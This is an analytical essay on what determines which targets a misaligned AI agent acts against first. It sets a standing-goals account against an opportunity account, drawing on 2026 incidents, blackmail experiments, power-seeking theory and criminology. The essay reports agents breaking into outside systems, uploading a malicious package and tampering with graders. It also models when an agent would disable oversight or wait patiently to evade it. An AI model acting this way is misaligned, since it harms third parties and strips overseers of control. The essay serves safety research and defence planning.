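# What determines which targets a misaligned AI agent acts against first

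## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Companies use agents to write software and deal with customers. AI developers and government institutes also test agents on hacking, to find out what malicious users could do with them. Sometimes an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, and it does so to a particular target. For example, it rewrites one file and leaves the rest alone, threatens one executive, or breaks into one company's servers.

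There are two competing accounts of what determines that target. The first is that it depends on the agent's lasting aims. An agent that keeps an aim from one task to the next has reason to remove whatever could thwart it, so its first targets should be the people and programs that supervise it, along with sources of power such as money and computers. The second is that it depends on circumstances, and the agent acts against whatever blocks its current task if it can reach the obstacle and nothing stops it. Either account can explain a good deal after the fact, but they lead to different predictions about what will happen next and different advice on where a defender should spend a limited budget.

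### What an agent consists of

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model cannot delete a file or send an email. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the software that lets it do so. A "harness" turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input, and other software connects the model to particular tools. The agent then runs in a loop in which it plans a step, takes it, observes the result and plans again. The question of targets arises largely because of this loop, which lets an agent that fails at step 40 try a way round the obstacle at step 41, as a program that answers only once cannot.

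The actions an agent can try depend on its access, which means everything it can already reach with its tools, permissions and network connection, or with credentials (passwords and digital keys) that it finds. Access therefore includes more than anyone meant to grant. If somebody saved a password in a file the agent can read, the agent has access to whatever that password opens.

Developers usually limit access with a sandbox, a computing environment that separates the agent from other systems. Sandboxes have openings, some of them deliberate. *Incident Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which virtual machines isolated the agents from the institute's systems but gave them access to the open internet so they could download tools. The sandbox therefore did little to protect anyone outside the institute.

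A grader, or scorer, is the program or model that scores an agent's work. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that automatic graders suit coding agents because it is fairly easy to check whether code runs and passes its tests. Developers use graders both to examine finished models and to train new ones, and the score determines which behaviour training strengthens. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, considers a coding agent scored by the number of test cases it passes. If some of those test cases are wrong, an agent that satisfies them too will outscore one that only writes correct code, so an agent can gain by focusing on what the grader rewards instead of on doing the job correctly.

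A capture-the-flag exercise combines these parts. Testers give the agent a fictional scenario, hide a piece of data (the flag) on another machine, and tell the agent to break in and retrieve it. These exercises are slightly awkward evidence because the agent is told to attack something, so only attacks on targets outside the assignment need explaining.

### What counts as acting against a target

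A misaligned action is one that departs from what the agent's developer or user wants or permits, whatever the cause. Its target is the person, organisation, system, account or file that the agent directs it at. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that year's incidents, uses a broader definition, a departure from a rule held by some specified audience, which can include outsiders. Audiences can disagree. For example, a developer may tolerate something that the owner of the affected server strongly objects to.

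The words "whatever its cause" matter because an agent can take misaligned actions without any private agenda. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them with it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) classed the episodes as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and reported no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. By September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic was calling the behaviour misaligned. The models had tended to read the evidence in whatever way favoured carrying on, and had kept at the task where this could do harm. The company still found no goals beyond the assigned task. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay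 on the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says that misalignment was always going to work this way, with agents doing harm in pursuit of an assignment.

The question excludes cases where an attacker hijacks an agent, for instance by planting instructions in a document that the agent reads. The attacker chooses the target in these cases, so they reveal little about how agents choose targets. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, from Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, distinguishes agents that serve as a route for someone else's attack from agents that become the attacker themselves.

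"Directs it at" also excludes people who are harmed by accident. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry so that a fictional company's systems would install it. Fifteen real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The agent did not know this company existed when it uploaded the package, so the company was at first a bystander victim, meaning someone harmed by an action that the agent directed elsewhere. The company became a target when the agent used credentials that the package had collected from the scanner to get further into the company's systems.

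By comparison, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a business because it shared a name with the fictional company in the exercise and the agent could reach it. The agent misidentified the business but did aim at it, so the business was a target from the start.

The package episode also shows that the first target can differ from the most harmful one. Before the upload, the agent tried and failed to use credentials for online payment services to buy a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. The break-in at the security company did the real damage, and it came much later. A theory of first targets predicts the agent's first move and does not rank targets by potential damage. The harm that follows depends on what the first move makes available.

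### Three meanings of "the agent's goal"

After an incident, people tend to say that the agent was pursuing its goal. They may mean its assigned task, the job it received in this run, such as making a set of tests pass. They may mean a standing goal, an aim it holds across tasks, such as gaining resources or avoiding modification. Quite often, they are describing only what the situation made easy. For example, an agent that uses a password it came across may have used it only because it was available, not because the agent was looking for passwords.

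Opportunity means the features of a situation that make an action possible, easy and unlikely to be stopped. These include access and task proximity, which is how directly acting against a target would remove an obstacle to the assigned task. A file that makes the agent fail has high task proximity, while the same company's payroll system has almost none, even if it is poorly secured.

The different meanings are hard to separate even in a laboratory. In 2025 Anthropic gave models control of the email at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the instructions told the model to promote American interests. The model then learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that day with a system that had different priorities, and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. Three different explanations fit their choice of target. The executive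 stood in the way of the goal in the model's instructions. He was also about to shut the model down, which would matter to a model with a standing goal of staying in operation. And his secret was in the inbox, in a scenario designed to close off gentler routes, for example by implying that the chief executive was out of reach. Anthropic partly separated these explanations by removing the threat of replacement or the conflict of goals. It found that either one without the other could still produce harmful behaviour, but the opportunity for blackmail remained throughout these tests.

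A standing goal is the hardest of the three to establish. An observer studying an animal can start from safe guesses about food, danger and mating. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that no such starting point exists for language models, and that researchers still dispute what drives they have, if any. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an agent had to find its way to a goal in a grid world. The agent's behaviour held up when researchers altered the grid without making it harder, as it should if the agent was heading for the goal. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals also swayed it.

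*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a description that helps predict what an AI will do, without making claims about its internal workings. A motivation in this sense can be as slight as a tendency to close brackets in code, and it can operate in only some contexts. "Standing goal" is best understood the same way. Saying that an agent has one means predicting that it will pursue the same aim in a different task. Reid and colleagues similarly caution that they use words like "plans" for output that people would associate with planning if a human produced it, without implying human-like understanding or intent.

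### A coding agent that cannot pass a test

Suppose a software company assigns an agent to repair a currency converter until all forty of its tests pass. Thirty-nine pass. The fortieth compares the converter's output with a table in another team's database, which the agent has no permission to open, so it cannot find out what the test requires. The right thing to do would be to stop and report this. But the agent could instead edit the test to accept any output, or open the other team's database with a password that someone left in a shared folder. It could also interfere with its supervision by disabling the monitoring program that can halt the run at any time, or by sending a false report to the engineer who reviews its work every evening.

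If an agent has a standing goal that requires long-run influence, its main obstacles are the monitor, which can end the run, and the engineer, whose report could lead the developer to retrain the model. On the goal account, the agent therefore targets these supervisors first, then the password, which might give it access to other things. The failing test hardly matters to it. This ranking rests on instrumental convergence, the argument that very different final aims make the same intermediate steps useful, including acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on what training selects for, draws a similar contrast between an AI that seeks long-run power, which will often try to disable oversight systems or steer the training of future models, and one that only wants a good score on the current task.

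The opportunity account reverses the order. The test file comes first, because the agent already has permission to edit it and changing one line removes the obstacle. The password comes next. The agent can reach it and it would help with the test, but using it takes an extra step and means entering another team's system. The supervisors come last, because disabling the monitor would still leave the fortieth test failing. This reasoning resembles routine activity theory in criminology, which takes the offender's motives as given and explains crime by a likely offender meeting a suitable target where no capable guardian is present.

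One look at the agent's logs can't decide between the goal account and the opportunity account. An agent with long-term aims might edit the test too, if a good score helps it get out of training and into use; *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that very different motives can produce the same cheating during training. Such an agent might also leave the monitor alone for months because it expects an attack to fail. The supervisors would then be its first target in priority but its last in time, so the goal account is hard to refute with logs that show no attack. An attack on the monitor doesn't prove a standing goal either. If the monitor blocks edits to test files, it has become an obstacle to the task, so the opportunity account predicts an attack on it too.

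Changing the situation is more informative. If the company repairs the fortieth test, the misbehaviour should stop under the opportunity account, because nothing blocks the task any longer. If the agent has a standing goal, the repair would not remove it, and the agent would still have a use for the password and a reason to get rid of the monitor.

Some motives fit both accounts. An agent might have a standing goal of getting a high score in every task it receives. Because the grader sets the score, the agent's first target would be the test file, as on the opportunity account. The difference would appear later, if a more capable agent found some larger and stranger way to secure its score.

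### What depends on the answer

The answer matters most in practice for deciding where to put defences. Lemieux and Abouzeid group controls by whether they are placed around the agent, the target or the setting. If standing goals determine the targets, the urgent work is around the agent: keeping monitors and logs out of its reach, and finding out what the model is disposed to do when more is at stake. If opportunity determines them, much of the work is more routine. Developers should repair broken tests, give agents an accepted way to stop when a task is impossible, remove passwords left in shared folders and check that the network is closed.

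The opportunity account also implies that more people need to worry. A stranger's poorly secured server may add nothing to an AI's long-term power and still be the quickest way to get a flag. In the British test, UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including attempts to deceive real people outside the institute, and concluded that the agent behind the most serious ones acted "to complete the task it had been set". No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. This fits the opportunity account, but only loosely. The agents already had internet access, so they had little need to break out, and the test cannot show what they would have done without that access.

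The answer also affects how much early incidents reveal about later ones. If an agent's situation determines its targets, an incident is mostly evidence about similar situations. Fixing those situations should help, and giving agents wider access should lead to new kinds of victims. If an agent's standing goals determine its targets, a record of minor offences against test files is less reassuring than it seems, because an agent with long-term aims may do best by behaving well until it has more to gain. The available evidence consists of research on human hackers and insiders, experiments that tempt agents or give them impossible tasks, and records of what agents did in 2026, which exist only where somebody noticed the behaviour and chose to publish it.

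## What theories of goal-directed agents predict

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated instrumental convergence, the argument behind the goal account, with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will also try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, because resources help with almost any goal, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care who loses out. It will protect its goal from being changed, because a later version with a different goal would stop playing chess. Omohundro expected almost every sufficiently powerful AI system to behave like this unless its designers took great care.

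### Which targets instrumental convergence implies

Bostrom (2012) generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. Many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals, because achieving them would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom named five, which the table applies to an agent at a software company, like the one that could not pass its fortieth test.

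| What the agent has reason to secure | Why it helps with most goals | Likely targets |
|---|---|---|
| Its own survival | An agent that no longer runs cannot act | The shutdown mechanism and whoever operates it |
| Its present goals | A retrained agent might pursue something else | The training process, and reviewers whose reports could lead to retraining |
| Better reasoning | Better plans succeed more often | Computing power and information |
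| Better technology | The same inputs produce more | Software tools and research files |
| Resources | Most plans use them | Money, computing power and credentials |

Bostrom's reasoning also suggests a rough order of targets. Software can copy itself, so an agent may care little whether any one copy survives, and Bostrom considers keeping the same goals more fundamental than survival. An agent whose goal lasts beyond a single run might therefore tolerate an engineer who stops that run but act against one whose report could lead to retraining.

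Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writes that unintended power-seeking might include an AI system making backup copies of itself, obtaining money or computing power, misleading people about its goals, and resisting attempts to monitor or retrain it. Carlsmith finds a rudimentary example in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded its agents only for hiding or seeking successfully, but they learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, because these affected who won.

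The thesis is less specific than such lists suggest. Bostrom wrote that an agent's instrumental values are predictable but "not the specific actions" it would take to realise them. An agent that needs computing power might request, rent or steal it, and the thesis does not predict from whom. Bostrom also noted that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to do it, or for agents competing with others of similar power. An agent in a company's sandbox, monitored by security staff and other programs, is in roughly that position.

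### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the informal argument with proofs about a simple mathematical model, the Markov decision process. The model has a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

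In this setting, a state gives the agent power if the agent can achieve many different goals from there. To measure this, Turner and colleagues take a range of possible reward functions, work out the best reward the agent could obtain from that state under each one, and average the results. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average. The average rises to 2/3 if it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, and to 3/4 with three states, so options are valuable even when the agent's goal is unknown.

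The next step in the proofs is to count the goals that favour each outcome. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a version of the video game Pac-Man simplified to three endings: the player dies immediately to a ghost, survives and eats a cherry, or survives and eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death is the best ending in two of them, and survival is best in the other four. If there were a thousand ways to survive, goals that favour survival would outnumber those that favour death by a thousand to one.

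Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, and prove that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid that state if the agent could settle elsewhere. This result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Real agents are rarely optimal, see only part of their surroundings, and may have only minutes to finish a job. The count of reward functions also gives every rearrangement of a goal equal weight, whereas developers choose goals deliberately, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

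Turner and Tadepalli showed that agents can tend to seek power even if they aren't optimal. It is enough for their decision procedure to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to others. Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game full of traps. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can send it elsewhere. They argue that a better explorer such as Go-Explore is much more retargetable, and that most rewards would lead a sufficiently capable algorithm out of the room. The tendency to seek power therefore grows with the range of outcomes an agent can bring about.

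The theorems best support the prediction that an agent would act against shutdown mechanisms. They give less support to the prediction that it would go after money and computing power, since Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They give very little support to the prediction that it would attack overseers. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower others, and the long-run results establish where agents tend to end up but not how they get there. For example, an agent can avoid shutdown by disabling the switch or by working well enough that nobody wants to use it.

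### Motivations and options

Carlsmith's 2021 report treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that might not hold for some systems. In one example, an AI running a power grid wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but the AI isn't seeking power unless it also does something like hacking into more computers to plan the routing. People often don't seek much power either, which Carlsmith explains by noting that gaining power usually takes a lot of effort. Most people have little reason to devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

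A later essay by Carlsmith, part of a series on how to solve the alignment problem, builds on this by separating an agent's motivations (what it values) from its options (what it could do, and with what results). The options matter only if the agent makes plans, considers ones that involve going rogue, and cares about consequences far enough ahead that it would have time to use any power it gains. For example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful.

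If these conditions hold, the agent compares its best rogue option with its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and then live on the run. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears failure, and how content she is with her job.

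In this framework, overseers, shutdown mechanisms, computing power and money all remain attractive to an agent with long-term aims, but each becomes a likely target only if the agent prefers the attempt, with its risks, to carrying on as normal. The likely targets therefore depend on the agent's motivations and options. Developers can reduce the danger by shaping either, and Carlsmith thinks that in practice they will need to do some of both.

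### Objections to convergence

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that neither a leading informal argument nor the theorems establish it. Power can be useful for most goals without being useful enough for an agent to take it from everyone else. This objection is weaker against predictions about first targets, because an agent needs only a mild preference for more computing power to steal some from a poorly secured server.

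Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but doubts how much it predicts, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing its final goals. This makes it harder to use the claim to predict which targets an agent acts against first. For example, control of a company's payment account and control of its test servers are both forms of power, and which is greater depends on what the agent is trying to do. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

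In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what instrumentally rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were random. The biases Gallow finds include one towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom expected, and one towards choices that leave less to chance. The second bias could lead an agent to act against an overseer who might step in at any moment, or to hold back because an attack that will probably fail is also a source of uncertainty.

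A more basic objection is that model failures are often incoherent. Given identical instructions, an agent might delete the wrong folder in one run and ask for permission in the next, without pursuing any particular goal in either. In the grid-world experiment described earlier, irrelevant cues that looked like goals swayed the agent. If most failures are like this, neither goals nor opportunity explains much about which target an agent acts against.

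Carlsmith's framework partly allows for this, because it requires an agent to be coherent enough to carry out its chosen plan. Longer plans are harder to carry out. If an agent has a 90% chance of staying on course at each step, it will complete a two-step plan 81% of the time and a twenty-step plan only 12% of the time. Editing a test file might take two steps, while disabling a monitoring system unnoticed might take twenty. Incoherence would therefore shift successful attacks towards easy targets, even among agents that prefer difficult ones. It would also cause some harm that fits neither account. Repeating the same run many times would help distinguish deliberate attacks from accidental harm, since a target that recurs is unlikely to be an accident.

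### A simple model of the choice

A short formula can combine these considerations. Suppose an agent gives each possible target a score:

score = pV − c − qL

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of success to the agent, c is the effort, q is the chance that someone catches the agent, and L is what the agent loses if caught. Doing nothing scores 0. The agent picks the target with the highest score, or does nothing if no target scores above 0. The formula resembles rational choice theory in criminology, which treats offenders as weighing likely gains against effort and risk. It also roughly matches Carlsmith's framework, with V as ambition and L as aversion to failure. The c term can include a reluctance to lie or steal.

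The numbers below are only illustrative. L is 20 throughout.

| Target | p | V | c | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Outside server | 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | −2 |
| Outside server, with a leaked password | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Oversight system | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Oversight system, with wide access | 0.6 | 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 53 |
| Oversight system, with wide access, for an agent that values only its task | 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | −1 |

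The agent begins with the grader. A 90% chance of a gain worth 10 has an expected value of 9, and subtracting 1 for effort and 2 for the risk of discovery leaves a score of 6. If the developer locks the grader so that tampering can't succeed, its score falls to −3, and the agent does nothing because the outside server also has a negative score, −2. But if somebody leaks a password for the server, the chance of success doubles, the server's score rises to 2, and the agent attacks it with the same values it had at the start.

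For an agent with a standing goal, a successful attack on the oversight system would be worth much more, since it could free the agent from supervision in every later task. But with a 5% chance of success and a 50% chance of discovery, the attack scores only −10. Wide access, such as administrator rights over the company's logs and alarms, raises the score to 53. The same attack scores −1 for an agent that values only its current task, because it has no use for lasting freedom.

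### Wider access gives goals more influence

A hypothetical company has two agents. One values only its current task, and the other has a standing goal that gives freedom from oversight a value of 100. While their access is narrow, both tamper with the grader, stop when the developer locks it, and attack the server when the password leaks. Their targets depend on opportunity, and an observer could not tell the agents apart. With wide access, the agent with the standing goal attacks the oversight system, while the other still prefers the grader.

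This fits Tarsney's view that convergence predicts more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power. Carlsmith's essay reaches a similar conclusion about an AI that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Such an AI would have little reason to worry about failure, and could probably find a route that its inhibitions did not rule out. Its choice would then depend on whether it values the result more than the alternative. In the model, greater skill has the same effect as greater access because both raise p.

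In the model, a strong enough goal can make the oversight system the best target even when access is narrow. At a 5% chance of success, this happens if V exceeds 420. But an agent with that much to gain may have as much to lose, because discovery could end its chances for good. If L is as large as V, the score becomes (p − q)V − c, which is negative whenever discovery is more likely than success. In that case, raising V lowers the score further.

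A better objection is that wide access removes obstacles. An agent with permission to open another team's database doesn't need to steal a password. This is a good reason to expect less misbehaviour from agents that care only about the task. It applies much less to agents with a standing goal, because they still gain as much from escaping oversight after solving the task. Wide access may therefore increase the difference between the two kinds of agent.

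Inhibitions could narrow the range of targets again. If training gave the agent an aversion to disabling oversight worth more than 53, the agent would leave the oversight system alone even with wide access. Carlsmith's report notes that training will presumably select strongly against power-seeking that developers can observe, though it is unclear how far this would extend to situations that training did not cover.

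Even if an agent had wide access and its goals determined what kind of target it sought, its choice among targets of that kind would still depend on opportunity. A standing goal may make computing power attractive, for example, but the agent has to take it from somebody, and a company with an exposed password is a more likely victim than a well-defended one.

### Why a patient agent may not act early

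The model so far treats each choice as the agent's last. An agent with a standing goal may expect better opportunities later, and it would lose those too if it were discovered now. Suppose the agent is certain that it will have wide access next year, when an attack on the oversight system will be worth 53. Being discovered today would then lose it 73 instead of 20. The server with the leaked password, which a task-bound agent would attack at a score of 2, now scores −8.6. A one-in-five chance of wide access would be just enough to push that score below 0. Tampering with the grader is safe enough that it still scores 0.7, but the agent would leave the grader alone too if its future prospects were worth more than 60.

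Early attacks would therefore come disproportionately from agents that are impatient or care only about the task. Tampered graders and raided servers would be little evidence of how many patient agents exist, since patient agents would mostly appear well behaved.

Bostrom described how such an agent might cooperate for as long as cooperation serves its final goal, then take "a sinister turn" once it expects to do better by other means. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of arguments about how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, summarises two accounts by AI researchers that follow the same pattern. In Paul Christiano's, a system that seeks influence first does what its overseers want, because that is the best way to gain influence when it has none. In Ajeya Cotra's, a model deceives its evaluators while humans remain in control and becomes motivated to seek power when that control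 slips.

Waiting also has risks. Developers often replace and retrain models, and an agent that expects to lose its goals next month has less to lose if it is discovered now. In the model, the loss from discovery no longer includes the extra 53, so the leaked password becomes worth using again. A patient agent might therefore act early if it faced a deadline, which is one reason researchers have staged threats of replacement in blackmail experiments.

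Patience also depends on judging the odds accurately. An agent that estimated its chance of defeating the oversight system at 50% when it was really 5% would attack now, even with 73 to lose, because it would calculate a score of 8.5 for the attack. If patient agents were common and often misjudged their chances, some of them should already have made clumsy attacks on their overseers. A long record without such attacks would be some evidence against both being true, but little evidence about patient agents that judge their chances well.

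Training also may not produce patient agents. *Threat Model Literature Review* lists as a weakness of Christiano's account that it does not make clear why training would be likely to find the strategy of playing along. The incoherence objection applies here too, because waiting is a very long plan. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last would have to decide to hold back every time. If it did so in 99.9% of runs, it would still reveal its misalignment in about ten of every ten thousand.

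## What opportunity theories of crime predict

Opportunity theories of crime start from the situation, whereas arguments from instrumental convergence infer an agent's targets from what it wants. Criminologists developed these theories to explain why crime is concentrated on particular streets, hours and victims, even though people who might commit it live almost everywhere. Most of them don't require any claim about what offenders ultimately want, which makes them easier to apply to software.

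### Offender, target and guardian

Routine activity theory comes from Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979). In this theory, a predatory crime can happen only when a likely offender and a suitable target are in the same place at the same time, without a capable guardian. A target is more suitable if it is valuable, visible, easy to reach, and easy to carry away or overpower. The guardian is usually someone ordinary, such as a neighbour who is at home.

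American crime rates rose steeply in the 1960s and early 1970s, although some of the conditions blamed for crime, such as poverty and unemployment, had improved for much of that time. Cohen and Felson argued that crime rose because daily life had moved away from the home. More women had paid jobs and more people lived alone, so more houses stood empty during the day. Televisions and other valuable goods were also getting lighter.

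To test this, they built a "household activity ratio". They added the number of married women in the labour force who lived with their husbands to the number of households without a married couple, then divided by the total number of households. In annual figures for 1947 to 1974, a higher ratio went with higher rates of all five crimes they examined, including burglary and homicide. That is weak evidence of a cause, since many other things changed in those decades. The changing pattern of burglary is stronger evidence. Between 1960 and 1975, daytime burglaries of homes roughly doubled as a share of all burglaries, while the share committed against businesses fell. A general rise in criminal inclination would not explain this shift from businesses to empty homes.

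Cohen and Felson deliberately set motive aside in their theory. Yar's *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'* (2005) contrasts "dispositional" explanations, which concern what makes some people inclined to break rules, with "situational" ones. Cohen and Felson chose a situational explanation because they thought dispositional ones had failed to account for trends in offending. They "take criminal inclination as given" and assume that there is no shortage of reasons to commit crimes. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that Felson later preferred the phrase "likely offender" to "motivated offender" so that the theory would not depend on motive.

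Later versions added two more people who can prevent a crime, alongside the guardian who protects the target. A handler, such as a parent, controls the offender, and a place manager, such as a landlord or bartender, controls the setting. For the coding agent that cannot pass its fortieth test, the handler is the developer who can halt or retrain the model. The place manager is whoever runs the sandbox and the shared folder with the password in it. A guardian has to be capable, so the owner of the other team's database counts as one only if they would notice a strange login in time to stop it.

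Routine activity theory therefore contradicts the goal account about overseers. A burglar who sees a neighbour at the window usually goes to another house and leaves the neighbour alone. Likewise, the theory predicts that supervision gives an agent a reason to choose a different target, and that the agent will act against its supervisors only if it can't get what it needs without dealing with them.

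### Effort, risk and familiar ground

Routine activity theory describes when a crime can happen but explains little about how an offender picks one of several unguarded targets. In Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish's rational choice theory, from the 1980s, offenders choose through the kind of weighing that the scoring formula in the previous section describes. Their rationality is limited, since they decide quickly and with poor information. Different crimes also involve different considerations, so a theory of burglary may not work for fraud.

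Patricia and Paul Brantingham's crime pattern theory concerns which targets an offender considers. In daily life, people get to know the areas around their home, workplace and favourite shops, and the routes between them. These places make up a person's awareness space, and offenders mostly find targets where it overlaps with good opportunities. Offending should therefore become rarer further from the offender's home, a pattern criminologists call distance decay. Travel also takes effort, and a burglar in an unfamiliar district doesn't know the escape routes and may stand out.

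An agent's awareness space would be what it has come across during its work, including the files it has opened, the addresses in its instructions and its search results. This can be much smaller than the set of things it has access to. An agent might have permission to reach ten thousand machines but have seen the names of only three. Crime pattern theory predicts that its first target will be one of those three, even if the most valuable machine is one it hasn't seen. The coding agent finds the password because it was already looking through the shared folder for the missing table.

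### How burglars in The Hague chose neighbourhoods

*How Do Residential Burglars Select Target Areas?* (Bernasco and Nieuwbeerta, 2005) tested several of these ideas together. The study used police records of 548 burglaries committed in The Hague between 1996 and 2001 by 290 residents of the city, each acting alone. For every burglary, the data included the neighbourhood the burglar chose and the other 88 the burglar could have chosen. Earlier studies had usually measured either how far offenders travelled or which areas had the most burglaries, and neither approach can separate an area's attractions from its closeness to the burglars.

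Their method, the conditional logit model, assumes that each neighbourhood has some utility for a burglar, meaning its overall appeal, and that the burglar chooses the neighbourhood with the highest utility. For neighbourhood number j:

U_j = S_j + e_j, where S_j = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₇x₇

Here U_j is the utility. The x terms are seven measured features of the neighbourhood, such as its average property value and its proximity to the burglar's home. Each β is a weight showing how much that feature matters, which the analysis estimates from the choices burglars made. S_j is therefore the part of the appeal that researchers can measure. The last term, e_j, covers everything else, such as a tip from a friend. Because researchers can't observe e_j, they can predict only the probability of each choice:

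P(j) = exp(S_j) / [exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + … + exp(S_89)]

The exponential function, exp, turns each measured appeal into a positive number. Dividing by the total for all 89 neighbourhoods makes the probabilities add up to 1. When a feature with weight β increases by one unit in a neighbourhood, the odds that the burglar chooses that neighbourhood are multiplied by exp(β).

This multiplier was 1.67 for each kilometre closer to the burglar's home. If two otherwise identical neighbourhoods were one and four kilometres away, the odds would favour the nearer one by 1.67 × 1.67 × 1.67, or about 4.7 to 1, so a burglar choosing only between them would pick it 82% of the time. The odds also rose by a factor of 1.35 for every thousand extra homes in a neighbourhood, and by 1.13 for every extra ten percentage points in its share of single-family houses, which are easier to get into than upstairs flats.

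Property value had no statistically detectable effect, with a multiplier of only 1.05 per €100,000. Bernasco and Nieuwbeerta had expected burglars to prefer wealthy areas, because burglars mostly want money. The lack of a detectable effect is the result most favourable to the opportunity account, but the estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a modest preference for wealth, and the price of a house is only a rough guide to what a burglar could carry out of it.

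The evidence on guardians is weaker. Bernasco and Nieuwbeerta had no direct measure of how closely residents watched their streets, so they used residential turnover and ethnic diversity as proxies. Turnover had no effect. They included diversity on the theory that residents of mixed areas know each other less well and are slower to recognise an outsider. Each ten-point increase in diversity, on a hundred-point scale, multiplied the odds of a burglar choosing an area by 1.15. But the effect was larger for burglars born abroad than for those born in the Netherlands, so it may partly reflect where a burglar could go without standing out.

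The city centre attracted slightly fewer burglaries than its distance from burglars' homes would suggest. This counts against a simple version of crime pattern theory, which predicts more burglaries there because most residents know the centre, so it should be in nearly every burglar's awareness space. Distance may therefore influence burglars more because travel takes effort than because they know distant areas less well, at least in a city small enough to cross by bicycle.

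The police solved about 7% of residential burglaries in The Hague, and the study covers only burglars they caught. Clearance rates did not vary systematically with neighbourhood features, which removes one possible bias. The sample could still be biased if burglars who work close to home are easier to catch than those who travel.

The design would suit AI agents better than burglars, because researchers can log everything an agent does. They could give an agent a blocked task and several possible targets, vary how easy each target is to reach, how directly it would help with the task and how much lasting power it offers, and estimate a weight for each feature. A large weight on lasting power, with the other two features held constant, would support the goal account. Researchers can't estimate these weights from an incident report that describes only the target the agent attacked, because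 it leaves out the targets the agent didn't choose, which are the equivalent of the other 88 neighbourhoods.

### What happens when a target is blocked

Situational crime prevention turns these theories into advice. Clarke and Cornish list five ways to make an offence less attractive: increase the effort, increase the risk, reduce the rewards, reduce provocations and remove excuses. At the software company, locking the test file increases the effort, and an alarm on the database increases the risk. Repairing the fortieth test removes the reward for cheating. Clear instructions about what to do when a test is wrong remove an excuse. Cornish also suggested writing out the steps of an offence as a script to find the earliest point where somebody could easily interrupt it. For the theft of data from the other team, that point is probably the password in the shared folder.

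The usual criticism is that offenders who find one target blocked will move to another (displacement), so prevention only changes who suffers. The conditional logit model can't show whether this happens, because it covers only burglaries that took place. If three neighbourhoods have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% of being chosen, and the first becomes impossible to burgle, the formula gives the other two 60% and 40%. Every burglary moves elsewhere because the formula doesn't include the option of not committing one.

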